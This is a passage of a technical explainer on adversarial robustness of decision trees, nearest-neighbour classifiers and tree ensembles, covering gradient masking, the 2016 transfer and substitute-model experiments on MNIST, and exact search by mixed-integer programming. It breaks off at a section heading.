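# Decision trees, nearest neighbours and gradient masking: when robustness to adversarial examples is real

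## Trees, nearest neighbours and attacks that follow gradients

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a small image. It receives the input as a list of numbers, called features, and learns from labelled examples. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods are among the older classifiers. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the nearest-neighbour method in 1951, and Tin Kam Ho created the first algorithm for random forests, which combine many trees, in 1995. Trees later became a standard tool in applied work. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report in *XGBoost* that their tree software was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015.

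Since about 2013 researchers have known that an attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the input very slightly. Most methods for finding such alterations use gradients. They compute how the classifier's error responds to a tiny change in each feature, then shift every feature in the direction that increases the error. These attacks fail on trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers because a tiny change to the input almost always leaves the output exactly the same, so the computation gives no useful direction. The failure might mean that the classifier is hard to fool, or only that the attack was unsuited to it, and the explanation differs from one classifier to the next.

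### How the classifiers reach a label

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a decision tree classifies an input. The input starts at the root and moves down. Each internal node holds one feature and one threshold, and the input goes to the left child if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold, and to the right child otherwise. It ends at a leaf, which holds the label. For example, the leaf at the end of the path "feature 1 at or below 0.50, feature 2 above 0.30" receives exactly the inputs that meet both conditions. These inputs form a box, and the boxes of all the leaves fill the input space without overlapping. All inputs in a box get the same label, however far apart they are.

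A random forest trains many trees on randomly varied versions of the task and returns the label that most of them choose. Boosted trees work by addition. The training procedure builds the trees one after another, each to reduce the error that the earlier ones left, and each leaf holds a number. For an input x the model adds up the numbers from the leaves that x reaches,

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

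and with two classes the sign of F(x) decides the label. The usual name, gradient boosting, invites a misunderstanding here. The gradient in Chen and Guestrin's derivation is the derivative of the error with respect to the model's *prediction*, and the training procedure uses it to choose the next tree. An attacker needs the derivative with respect to the *input*, which is a different quantity.

The gradient of a tree-based model gives an attacker no direction to follow. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) describes XGBoost as fitting "a finite sum of regression trees". Each tree is a step function, and so is their sum, so even the score used to choose the label changes only in jumps. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) states that the gradient of such a model does not exist. More precisely, it is zero inside each region where the score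 is constant and undefined on the boundary between two regions.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has almost no training phase. It stores the labelled examples, finds the k closest to a new input and returns their most common label. With k = 1, each stored example determines the label of all points closer to it than to any other example, a region called its Voronoi cell. If a "cat" example is at 0.40 on some scale and a "dog" example is at 0.60, the boundary between their cells is at 0.50. With larger k, each region is the set of inputs that share the same k nearest neighbours, and the label cannot change until another stored example replaces one of them.

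None of this limits how narrow a region may be. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) notes that a tree with L leaves divides the input space into L regions, while an ensemble (trees whose outputs are combined) of T such trees can divide it into as many as L to the power T. With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of those combinations are empty, because an input can reach all the leaves in a combination only if their boxes overlap. But an ensemble can still have a region boundary very close to almost any input, and a flat output at that input doesn't show how close the boundary is.

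### Adversarial examples, budgets and distances

In the cases below, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines the term more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Goodfellow (2018) argues for that wider usage in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, with a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as his example. A large advantage of the narrower definition is that it allows robustness to be measured.

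A norm measures the size of a change by turning a list of feature changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single feature, ℓ2 is straight-line distance, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and ℓ0 is the number of features changed. The same change can have very different sizes in different norms. For example, brightening each of the 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm.

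A perturbation budget only makes sense if changes within it don't change the true class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this as an underlying assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and add that a sensible norm depends on the task. For binary features, counting the number of changed features may suit better than ℓ∞. Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded contest a toy game that is valuable for research because it is clear and difficult, but a poor model of what real attackers do.

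Two quantities carry most of the argument from here on. The minimum adversarial distance of an input x is the size of the smallest change that alters the label which the classifier f gives it:

r*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. An input counts only if the classifier labels the unchanged input correctly and r*(x) is larger than ε. A few hundred random test inputs are enough to estimate ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the worst point in an infinite set around each input, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing it exactly is usually intractable.

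### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of mostly smooth operations, so its loss, the number that measures how wrong the output is, has a derivative with respect to each feature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned that into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

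x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, L the loss, and ∇ₓL its gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to the features. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL for a small change δ. If no feature may move by more than ε, an attacker increases this approximate loss most by moving every feature by the full ε, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative.

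The attack works because many small changes add up. If a linear model has n features and weights of average size m, the attack shifts its output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays at ε. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The straight-line approximation is exact for a linear model, so no other change within the same limit could have shifted the output further towards the wrong class for any of those images.

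Networks bend, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The step size α is usually well below ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any input that has stepped outside the budget back to the nearest permitted point. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks.

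That may well be true of the networks they studied. But it would be an odd general standard of security, because a decision tree withstands every attack that uses only gradients, whatever its thresholds are.

### A tree with one split

Suppose a tree has one feature, x, and one split, at x = 0.50. It labels inputs at or below 0.50 "low" and inputs above 0.50 "high". Two test inputs, 0.51 and 0.90, both have the true class "high", and the attacker can change each by at most 0.05.

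The loss at 0.51 depends only on the leaf that the input reaches. Inputs of 0.5099 and 0.5101 reach the same leaf, so the loss is constant around 0.51 and its derivative there is zero. The same holds at 0.90. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM changes neither input, and neither do a hundred steps of PGD from the same starting points.

| Input | Gradient | Result of FGSM | Nearest "low" input | Minimum adversarial distance | Adversarial example within 0.05? |
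|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | no |

An evaluator who ran only these attacks would record two failures and report a robust accuracy of 100 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. One input is forty times as far from the wall as the other, but the attack behaves identically on both, so its failure doesn't show which one is safe. The distances in the table come from a different computation. For every leaf with another label, Chen and colleagues calculate how far the input must move to enter that leaf's box, and take the smallest distance.

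PGD often begins from a random point within the budget, so it can succeed here by chance. Around 0.51 the permitted range runs from 0.46 to 0.56, and 40 per cent of it is labelled "low", so a random start has a 40 per cent chance of landing on an adversarial example. The gradient contributes nothing to this. If the input had to cross ten such thresholds on ten features at once, the chance would fall to 0.4 to the tenth power, about one in ten thousand. Estimating the gradient numerically, by comparing the loss at two nearby points, has the same problem, because the estimate is zero unless the two points happen to fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

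### What a success, a proof and a failure establish

If an attacker changes the label by moving an input a distance d, the minimum adversarial distance is at most d. It may be much less, since a better attack could find a smaller change. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness. A certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the label, gives a lower bound. The two bounds are equal when a computation finds the minimum distance itself, as with the single-split tree.

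A failed attack does not prove any lower limit on the size of the change needed to fool a model. Chen and colleagues explain that attacks cannot give such guarantees because most of them may miss the smallest change that works. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) write that it is often extremely hard to tell whether a model is robust or the attacks are too weak, and that this confusion had already led to premature claims that neural networks were robust.

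The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy over a whole test set. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, an attack succeeds on 200 of those, and a verifier certifies 600 as robust. Robust accuracy is then between 60 and 75 per cent, with 150 inputs undecided. If the classifier is a tree and the attack is FGSM, the attack succeeds on none, and the upper bound rises to 95 per cent, which is the ordinary accuracy the evaluator knew before the attack.

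Published tables do not always make clear that an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a study of neural networks, does label its attack results as upper bounds. On one handwritten-digit network, its bound and the one from a PGD attack differed by over 22 per cent. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) calls the share of inputs that survive an attack simply "robust accuracy", although the paper is about how far such numbers can mislead. It re-evaluates seven defences, repairs the attacks against them, and finds that the claims for six further models may be unreliable.

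Failed attacks persuade people that a defence works, sometimes rightly. Carlini and colleagues accept that confidence in a defence can come only from determined but failed attempts to break it. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the more often that attack succeeds on fragile inputs. If an attack breaks nine fragile inputs in ten, surviving it multiplies the odds that an input is robust by ten. FGSM breaks none of a tree's fragile inputs, so surviving it doesn't change the odds.

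Each certificate covers only a particular input and a particular norm. Carlini and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about the next input. Goodfellow notes that a network that held up well against ℓ∞ changes failed against ℓ1 changes, and that certified defences have the same problem.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming such an attacker by default, following the old principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Researchers who work on neural networks use "white-box" and "gradient-based" almost interchangeably, but a white-box attack on a tree doesn't need gradients. The attacker can open the one-split tree, read the threshold of 0.50 and subtract to find how far the input is from it.

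In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. The first model is often a substitute trained to imitate the target from the labels the target returns, and it usually has gradients. Suppose the substitute is a smooth curve that switches from "high" to "low" at 0.505, close to the tree's real threshold. FGSM on the substitute moves 0.51 by the full budget to 0.46, and the tree gives the wrong label. An attacker seeking the smallest possible change would instead stop just past the substitute's boundary, perhaps at 0.504, where the tree still returns "high". That attack fails, although there was an adversarial example 0.004 lower. Failed transfer attacks therefore need the same caution as failed gradient-based attacks, since they may reflect only a poor match between substitute and target.

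A label-only attacker sees just the labels the target returns. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an input that already has the wrong label, however far it is from the original. It then takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. In one dimension, repeatedly halving the interval is enough. If the attacker knows that 0.20 is "low" and 0.51 is "high", it tries the midpoint, 0.355, then 0.4325, then 0.47125. All three are labelled "low", and the last is 0.039 from 0.51, inside the budget. Three labels are therefore enough to expose the fragile input, which no number of gradient steps could do. The same search from 0.90 approaches 0.50 and never finds a "low" input within 0.40 of the original. Real inputs have hundreds of features, and the hard part is then choosing a direction. Brendel and colleagues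 remark that searching along random lines gives changes orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks.

### Gradient masking

A model with gradient masking appears robust because its gradients are missing or don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, but those examples still exist close to the original inputs.

The term "gradient masking" dates from a 2016 paper on attacks that use substitute models, and a 2018 audit of neural-network defences listed signs of it. Goodfellow and Papernot illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* An image classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", and an attacker can see the cat probability rise as the pixels change. The classifier's owner then makes it report only "airplane". Small changes to the image no longer affect the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow,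 but the model still classifies the same images as cats.

Trees resemble that image classifier closely, but not completely. The classifier's owner hid a smooth score that still exists inside the model, whereas a tree has no smooth score to hide, and its flatness is not an attempt to impress an evaluator. That flatness meets half of the definition of gradient masking at every input. The other half requires an adversarial example within the budget, so it depends on both the input and the budget. With a budget of 0.05, the one-split tree shows gradient masking at 0.51 and real robustness at 0.90. With a budget of 0.40, it is no longer robust at 0.90 either, although the gradient at both points is unchanged.

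## The 2016 transfer experiments on handwritten digits

An attacker who cannot follow a tree's gradient can make adversarial examples using another model and try them on the tree. Before 2016, most research on such transfer attacks involved at least one neural network. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested these attacks among five kinds of classifier, including trees and nearest neighbours. The tree was the easiest target, while the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the attacks. Both results need careful reading because the experiments allowed large changes to the images, and the attack on the tree changed them much less than the attacks on the other classifiers did.

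### Five classifiers, two kinds of transfer

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier must identify the digit. The five classifiers were a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM, which separates classes by flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the training examples), a single decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

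To measure transfer within a technique, Papernot and colleagues split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one classifier of each kind on each set. They made 10,000 adversarial examples on each classifier and counted how many the other four of its kind misclassified. To measure transfer across techniques, they trained one classifier of each kind on all 50,000 training images and tested its adversarial examples on the others and on the majority vote of all five.

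The network and the logistic regression have usable gradients, so FGSM was enough to attack them. The attack on the SVM moved the image at right angles to a flat decision boundary. The tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier needed new attack methods.

### Walking a tree to another leaf

The attack uses the decision tree's stored thresholds. It starts at the leaf that the image reaches, goes up to the parent node, and searches the parent's other branch for a leaf with a different label. If there is none, it goes up another level and searches again. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes each pixel that would otherwise send the image down the wrong branch. Papernot and colleagues believed this was the first algorithm for making adversarial examples on decision trees.

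The attack does not look for the smallest change. Suppose a tree splits first on pixel A at 0.50 and labels every image above that "7". The other images go to a split on pixel B at 0.30, which labels those at or below the threshold "7" and the rest "3". An image with A = 0.49 and B = 0.90 is a "3". The attack goes up one level, finds the "7" leaf on the other side of the split on B, and lowers B from 0.90 to 0.30. This changes B by 0.60, although raising A by slightly more than 0.01 would also have produced a "7". The size of the attack's change is therefore a valid but loose upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. Exact search, which came later, finds the smaller change.

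### A smoothed version of nearest neighbours

For nearest neighbours, Papernot and colleagues built a differentiable imitation of the classifier and ran FGSM on that. In this smoothed version every stored example votes, not only the nearest, with a weight that falls as its distance from the input grows:

f(x) = Σ_z e^(−‖z − x‖²) · Y_z / Σ_z e^(−‖z − x‖²).

The sums run over all stored examples z, and Y_z is the label of z, a list with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class. Papernot and colleagues call this a "soft-min" because it gives closer examples more weight instead of selecting only the one at the minimum distance.

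In the earlier example, a "cat" is stored at 0.40, a "dog" at 0.60, and the input is at 0.45. The nearest-neighbour classifier returns "cat" at both 0.45 and 0.46, so its output doesn't show which way to move the input. The smoothed version gives "cat" 50.5 per cent of the vote at 0.45 and 50.4 per cent at 0.46. That small drop is enough for FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient. With a budget of 0.10, FGSM moves the input to 0.55, where the original classifier returns "dog".

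The same thing happens with images. If the classifier has stored only one 3 and one 8, the logarithm of the ratio between their votes is

‖z₈ − x‖² − ‖z₃ − x‖²,

and its gradient with respect to x is 2(z₃ − z₈). To turn a 3 into an 8, the attack therefore brightens every pixel in which the stored 8 is brighter and darkens every pixel in which the stored 3 is brighter. It pushes the image towards a stored example of another class.

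A smoothed version of the classifier can disagree with the original. With a second "dog" at 0.65, an input at 0.48 is still nearest to the "cat", but the smoothed version gives "cat" only 34 per cent because the two dogs together outweigh it. An attack that stopped as soon as the smoothed version changed its label could therefore leave the original classifier's label unchanged.

### What transferred and what did not

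Adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regression models at rates above 94 per cent, and between any two neural networks at rates of at least 49 per cent. Transfer was weaker between two SVMs, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the robustness of decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers "could simply stem from their non-differentiability".

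That explanation is doubtful, because a transfer attack never uses the target's gradient. A more likely explanation for the trees is that the leaf-walking attack changes only the few pixels on one path through one tree. A tree trained on different images may split on other pixels, in which case the changes don't affect its prediction. For nearest neighbours, the attack moves an image towards particular stored examples, and the other four classifiers had stored none of those examples.

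The results across techniques are also evidence against the idea that non-differentiability protects a classifier. The decision tree, which is non-differentiable, misclassified 87.42 per cent of the adversarial examples made on logistic regression, and the SVM misclassified 91.43 per cent. Papernot and colleagues call the tree the most vulnerable of their classifiers, with rates from 47.20 to 89.29 per cent, but they do not name the source model at either end of that range, so the figure for logistic regression is more useful. The neural network was the most resistant, with rates from 0.82 to 38.27 per cent, and they describe the nearest-neighbour classifier as resilient too. The majority vote misclassified 44.14 per cent of the examples made on logistic regression, so it offered only partial protection.

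Yang and colleagues later cited these experiments in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* to support the claim that adversarial examples made on other models fail to transfer to non-parametric methods, which include both decision trees and nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour result fits this claim, but the decision-tree result contradicts it.

### Large budgets, ordinary errors and a missing noise test

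The experiments across techniques used ε = 0.25 and those within a technique used 0.3, so each pixel could change by up to 25 or 30 per cent of its range. Two years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had defended using 0.25 on MNIST because the images are nearly binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after the change. Pixels without ink stay at or below 0.25 and inked pixels at or above 0.75, so they remain easy to tell apart. This is a fair defence, but the change still isn't small, and transfer rates depend heavily on ε. In a neural network experiment from the companion paper discussed below, the rate rose from 22.35 per cent at ε = 0.25 to 85.22 per cent at ε = 0.5.

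The sizes of the changes also differed between attacks. Papernot and colleagues tuned their methods so that the examples made on the network, the logistic regression and the SVM had an average ℓ1 size of 11.5 per cent in each case. They could not tune the leaf-walking attack on the tree in this way, and its changes averaged only 1.05 per cent. Examples made on the tree had far less chance of fooling the other classifiers, so their transfer rates cannot be compared with those from the other sources, and little can be learned about the target from a low rate.

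The reported rates may also overstate transfer. The paper's formula for transfer counts the images whose label changes, but its experiments count all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, including images it would have got wrong anyway. This matters most for the lowest rates. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error of 0.94 per cent for a neural network on unchanged MNIST images, so a transfer rate of 0.82 per cent may include no transfer.

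However, ordinary errors cannot explain the tree's result. Suppose the tree mislabelled 15 per cent of the unchanged images and still mislabelled all of them after the attack. The other 72.42 percentage points of error would have to come from the 85 per cent it had classified correctly, so the attack would still have made it mislabel about 85 per cent of those.

It is harder to tell whether the direction of the change mattered to the tree. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by the linear behaviour that many models share. On their account, models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that exploits one model's weights also exploits the others'. In one of their tests, when a neural network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. Shared linear behaviour accounts well for transfer from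 logistic regression to a linear SVM. But a tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold instead of computing a weighted sum, so a large enough change in any direction might change its prediction.

Random changes of the same size would have tested this, but Papernot and colleagues do not appear to have tried them. In a linear model, random changes mostly cancel out. With 784 pixels, randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel shifts the output by roughly one twenty-eighth as much as FGSM does, because the shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels instead of the number itself. The changes do not cancel out in a tree. Suppose an image passes ten splits, each on a different pixel that lies within 0.25 of its threshold. Random changes of 0.25 up or down cross any one threshold half the time and at least one of the ten 99.9 per cent of the time. The image then reaches a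 different leaf, often one with a different label.

If random changes had fooled the tree on 80 per cent of the images, logistic regression would explain little of the tree's 87.42 per cent failure rate. A figure of 15 per cent would mean the transfer was real. Without a test of random changes, the claim that adversarial examples transfer to trees is weaker, but the tree is no more robust, because it failed on those images either way.

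### Training a substitute

So far the attacker has had the original training data. The companion paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), describes an attacker who has only a few images of their own and the labels that the target returns. This attacker trains a substitute model in rounds.

The attacker starts with a small set of images, 100 in most of the MNIST experiments, obtains the target's label for each and trains the substitute on them. For every image x in the set, the attacker then adds a new one,

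x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)),

where F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave x, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the larger set. The gradient here serves to choose informative questions. It picks out the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and those are the places where its guess about the target most needs checking. Papernot, Jha and colleagues also tried choosing the new images at random, and substitutes trained on those failed to learn.

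The set doubles each round, so three rounds take 800 labels and six take 6,400. Both papers include two refinements. The periodic step size reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range. Reservoir sampling extends only a random sample of images in later rounds, which reduces the labels needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

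Papernot and colleagues measured how often each substitute gave the same label as its target on the 10,000 test images. The table gives the match rates in per cent after nine rounds.

| Substitute | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Nearest neighbours | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 81.83 | 62.75 |
| Network, periodic step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 85.67 | 61.10 |
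| Network, periodic step and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 82.46 | 48.62 |
| Logistic regression | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 70.74 | 38.44 |
| Logistic regression, periodic step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 71.02 | 34.14 |
| Logistic regression, periodic step and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 70.92 | 41.93 |

A neural network imitated the nearest-neighbour classifier about as well as it imitated an SVM, but it imitated the tree badly. The periodic step raised the match rate for every other target but lowered it for the tree. The substitute agreed with the tree on 61.10 per cent of the 10,000 unaltered images. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's lack of a derivative may be the reason. That explanation is more plausible here than it was for transfer, because a smooth model has to reproduce a function made of jumps.

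They also attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained on MNIST and hosted online. With a logistic regression substitute, 800 labels and ε = 0.3, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 per cent of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94 per cent. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, according to its documentation, and Google had not disclosed its method, so these results don't show that the full attack works on a tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. For those two, both papers give match rates as evidence that the method carries over, though *Transferability in Machine Learning* identifies trees as the exception.

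### Nearest neighbours as the example of gradient masking

The companion paper introduces the term "gradient masking" in its discussion of defences. Papernot, Jha and colleagues use it for methods that build a model which "does not have useful gradients". Their example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They argue that such methods make it hard to construct adversarial examples directly, but that the resulting models are often still vulnerable to examples that fool a smooth version of the same model.

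A model with no gradient meets the definition of gradient masking only if adversarial examples also exist close to its inputs. To support this second condition for nearest neighbours, Papernot, Jha and colleagues rely on *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues. They write that this earlier work had shown nearest neighbours to be vulnerable to adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the model.

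That paper contains no experiment on nearest neighbours. Its closest test is of a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre. Like a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier, an RBF network depends on distance, but it learns its centres instead of storing every training image. At ε = 0.25, the RBF network had an error rate of 55.4 per cent under FGSM, compared with 99.9 per cent for a linear classifier. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2 per cent, and Goodfellow and colleagues list RBF networks among the models that resist adversarial examples. The citation therefore does not support the claim and, if anything, is evidence against it.

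Better evidence comes from the soft-min attack in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. Adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of a nearest-neighbour classifier fooled the original classifier more often than they fooled nearest-neighbour classifiers with other stored images, though they fooled those at non-negligible rates too. So adversarial examples did exist for some images within a budget of 0.3, and gradient masking is a reasonable description of those cases at that budget. We cannot tell from this experiment how many such cases there would be at 0.1.

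The companion paper makes a stronger case against two defences for neural networks. One was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a network this way with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12 per cent of images when applied to the network itself, and on 38.54 per cent when applied to a substitute. An attacker with full knowledge of the network did worse than one who had seen only its labels, so the network's own gradients must have been misleading. When they raised the training ε to 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.91 and 1.31 per cent, and the substitute no longer gave a large advantage.

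The other defence was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. It stopped FGSM attacks computed on the network itself, but adversarial examples made on a substitute model succeeded at every setting the researchers tried. They suspect that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training images, while the substitute keeps usable gradients. They conclude that defending against finite changes is more promising than defending against infinitesimal ones.

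### What a failed transfer attack shows

A transfer attack can fail because the source model matches the target poorly, as happened with the one-split tree. The 2021 survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* reports experiments suggesting that adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, even non-robust ones.

A failed attack is more informative when the substitute closely matches the target, but it is hard to say how much more. Papernot, Jha and colleagues write that there is "no strong correlation" between a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate. They base this on three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier. The least accurate, at 60.12 per cent, transferred as well as the others or better. However, they also list test accuracy and transfer rate at ε = 0.4 for nine MNIST substitutes of different designs, and the correlation between the two works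 out at about 0.88. It is still about 0.81 without the one substitute that shares the target's design. Nine substitutes for one neural network are limited evidence, but they suggest that a poor match weakens an attack.

Even with a perfect match rate, a failed transfer would not prove that the tree is robust, because the match rate measures agreement only on ordinary images, not where the models' boundaries lie between them. Suppose that pixels A and B are either both dark or both bright in every test image. The substitute uses only A, and the tree splits only on B, at 0.50. The two models can then agree on every test image. The substitute's gradient for B is zero, so FGSM on the substitute changes only A and never changes the tree's label. Yet if an image has B = 0.55, lowering B by slightly more than 0.05 changes the tree's label.

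The direct transfer results show that the tree was fragile at ε = 0.25. Failed attacks through a substitute would be weak evidence of robustness, because the substitute matches the tree only 61 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier's resistance to other models' examples is real. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the tree and the SVM on most images but fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier far less often at the same budget, so it was less sensitive to those particular changes. However, the soft-min attack found more effective changes, so the classifier's minimum adversarial distances remain unknown. Measuring them requires an attack that works directly from the positions of the stored examples.

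## Exact search for adversarial examples in tree ensembles

The leaf-walking attack finds a change to the input that alters a single tree's label, but not the smallest such change. In an ensemble, it may not alter the label, because the other trees can outvote that one. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, gave a method for finding the minimum adversarial distance for a whole ensemble without using gradients. They had circulated a first version in 2015, a year before the researchers who ran the transfer experiments presented what they believed was the first attack on trees. Such attacks remained rare, and *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) still describes them as poorly studied.

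### Three trees and a vote

Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one split each. The first tree votes "high" if x₁ exceeds 0.5 and "low" otherwise, and the other two do the same with x₂ and x₃. The majority decides the label. The input (0.60, 0.55, 0.90) gets three "high" votes.

The gradient is zero for all three features. Changing one feature at a time doesn't help an attacker who sees only labels, because lowering x₂ to 0 changes one vote and the label stays "high" by two votes to one. At least two of the three votes have to change, which leaves four possible combinations.

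| Votes changed | Changes to the features | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.10 and 0.05 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.112 | 0.10 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.10 and 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.412 | 0.40 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.05 and 0.40 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.403 | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.415 | 0.40 |

Moving x₁ by 0.10 and x₂ by 0.05 is the smallest adversarial change in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and no adversarial change is smaller in ℓ0. The minimum adversarial distance in ℓ∞ is therefore 0.10. We can list every possibility for three trees, but not for a thousand.

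### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program minimises a quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the 2015 version of their work, Kantchelian and colleagues used such a program to find the nearest input with a different label, and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

Each feature gets a variable f, its value in the new input. Each split gets a variable s that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means that the new input goes left. For a split at 0.5 on a feature between 0 and 1, two inequalities tie s to f:

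(0.5 + η)(1 − s) ≤ f ≤ 1 − 0.5s.

The constraints force f to be at most 0.5 if s = 1 and at least 0.5 + η if s = 0, where η is a tiny constant used to approximate the strict inequality f > 0.5.

Each leaf gets a variable q, which must be 1 if the new input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Take the leaf for "feature 1 at or below 0.50, feature 2 above 0.30", with s₁ and s₂ for the two splits. The constraints are

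q ≤ s₁, q ≤ 1 − s₂, q ≥ s₁ + (1 − s₂) − 1.

The first two constraints make q 0 if either condition fails, and the last makes it 1 if both hold. All the trees use the same feature variables, so the solver cannot set x₁ below 0.5 in one tree and above 0.5 in another.

The label constraint applies to the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its q. If the original input had a negative total, the new one must have a total of zero or more. In the vote example the total must become negative instead, which requires s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 2.

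Finally, each feature gets a variable b that limits its change: −b ≤ f − x ≤ b. Minimising the sum of the b's gives the ℓ1 distance. For ℓ∞, the program minimises one number B that no b may exceed. For ℓ0, each b becomes a yes-or-no variable for whether the feature may change. For ℓ2, the program minimises the sum of the squares of the b's, which makes the objective quadratic and the problem usually harder to solve.

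With 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 784 pixels, the paper's formulas give at most about 32,600 variables and 111,600 constraints. There are far more leaf combinations, but the solver doesn't list them. It uses branch and bound, which first solves an easier problem in which each s may be a fraction. In the vote example, the solver can then satisfy every constraint by lowering each feature by only 0.017. This fractional solution doesn't correspond to a real input, but it proves that the true distance is at least 0.017.

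The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If s₃ = 1, x₃ must fall to 0.5, so the distance is at least 0.40. If s₃ = 0, both s₁ and s₂ must be 1, and the distance is 0.10. The solver can now stop, because it has found an input at 0.10 and proved that no other is closer.

### Symbolic prediction

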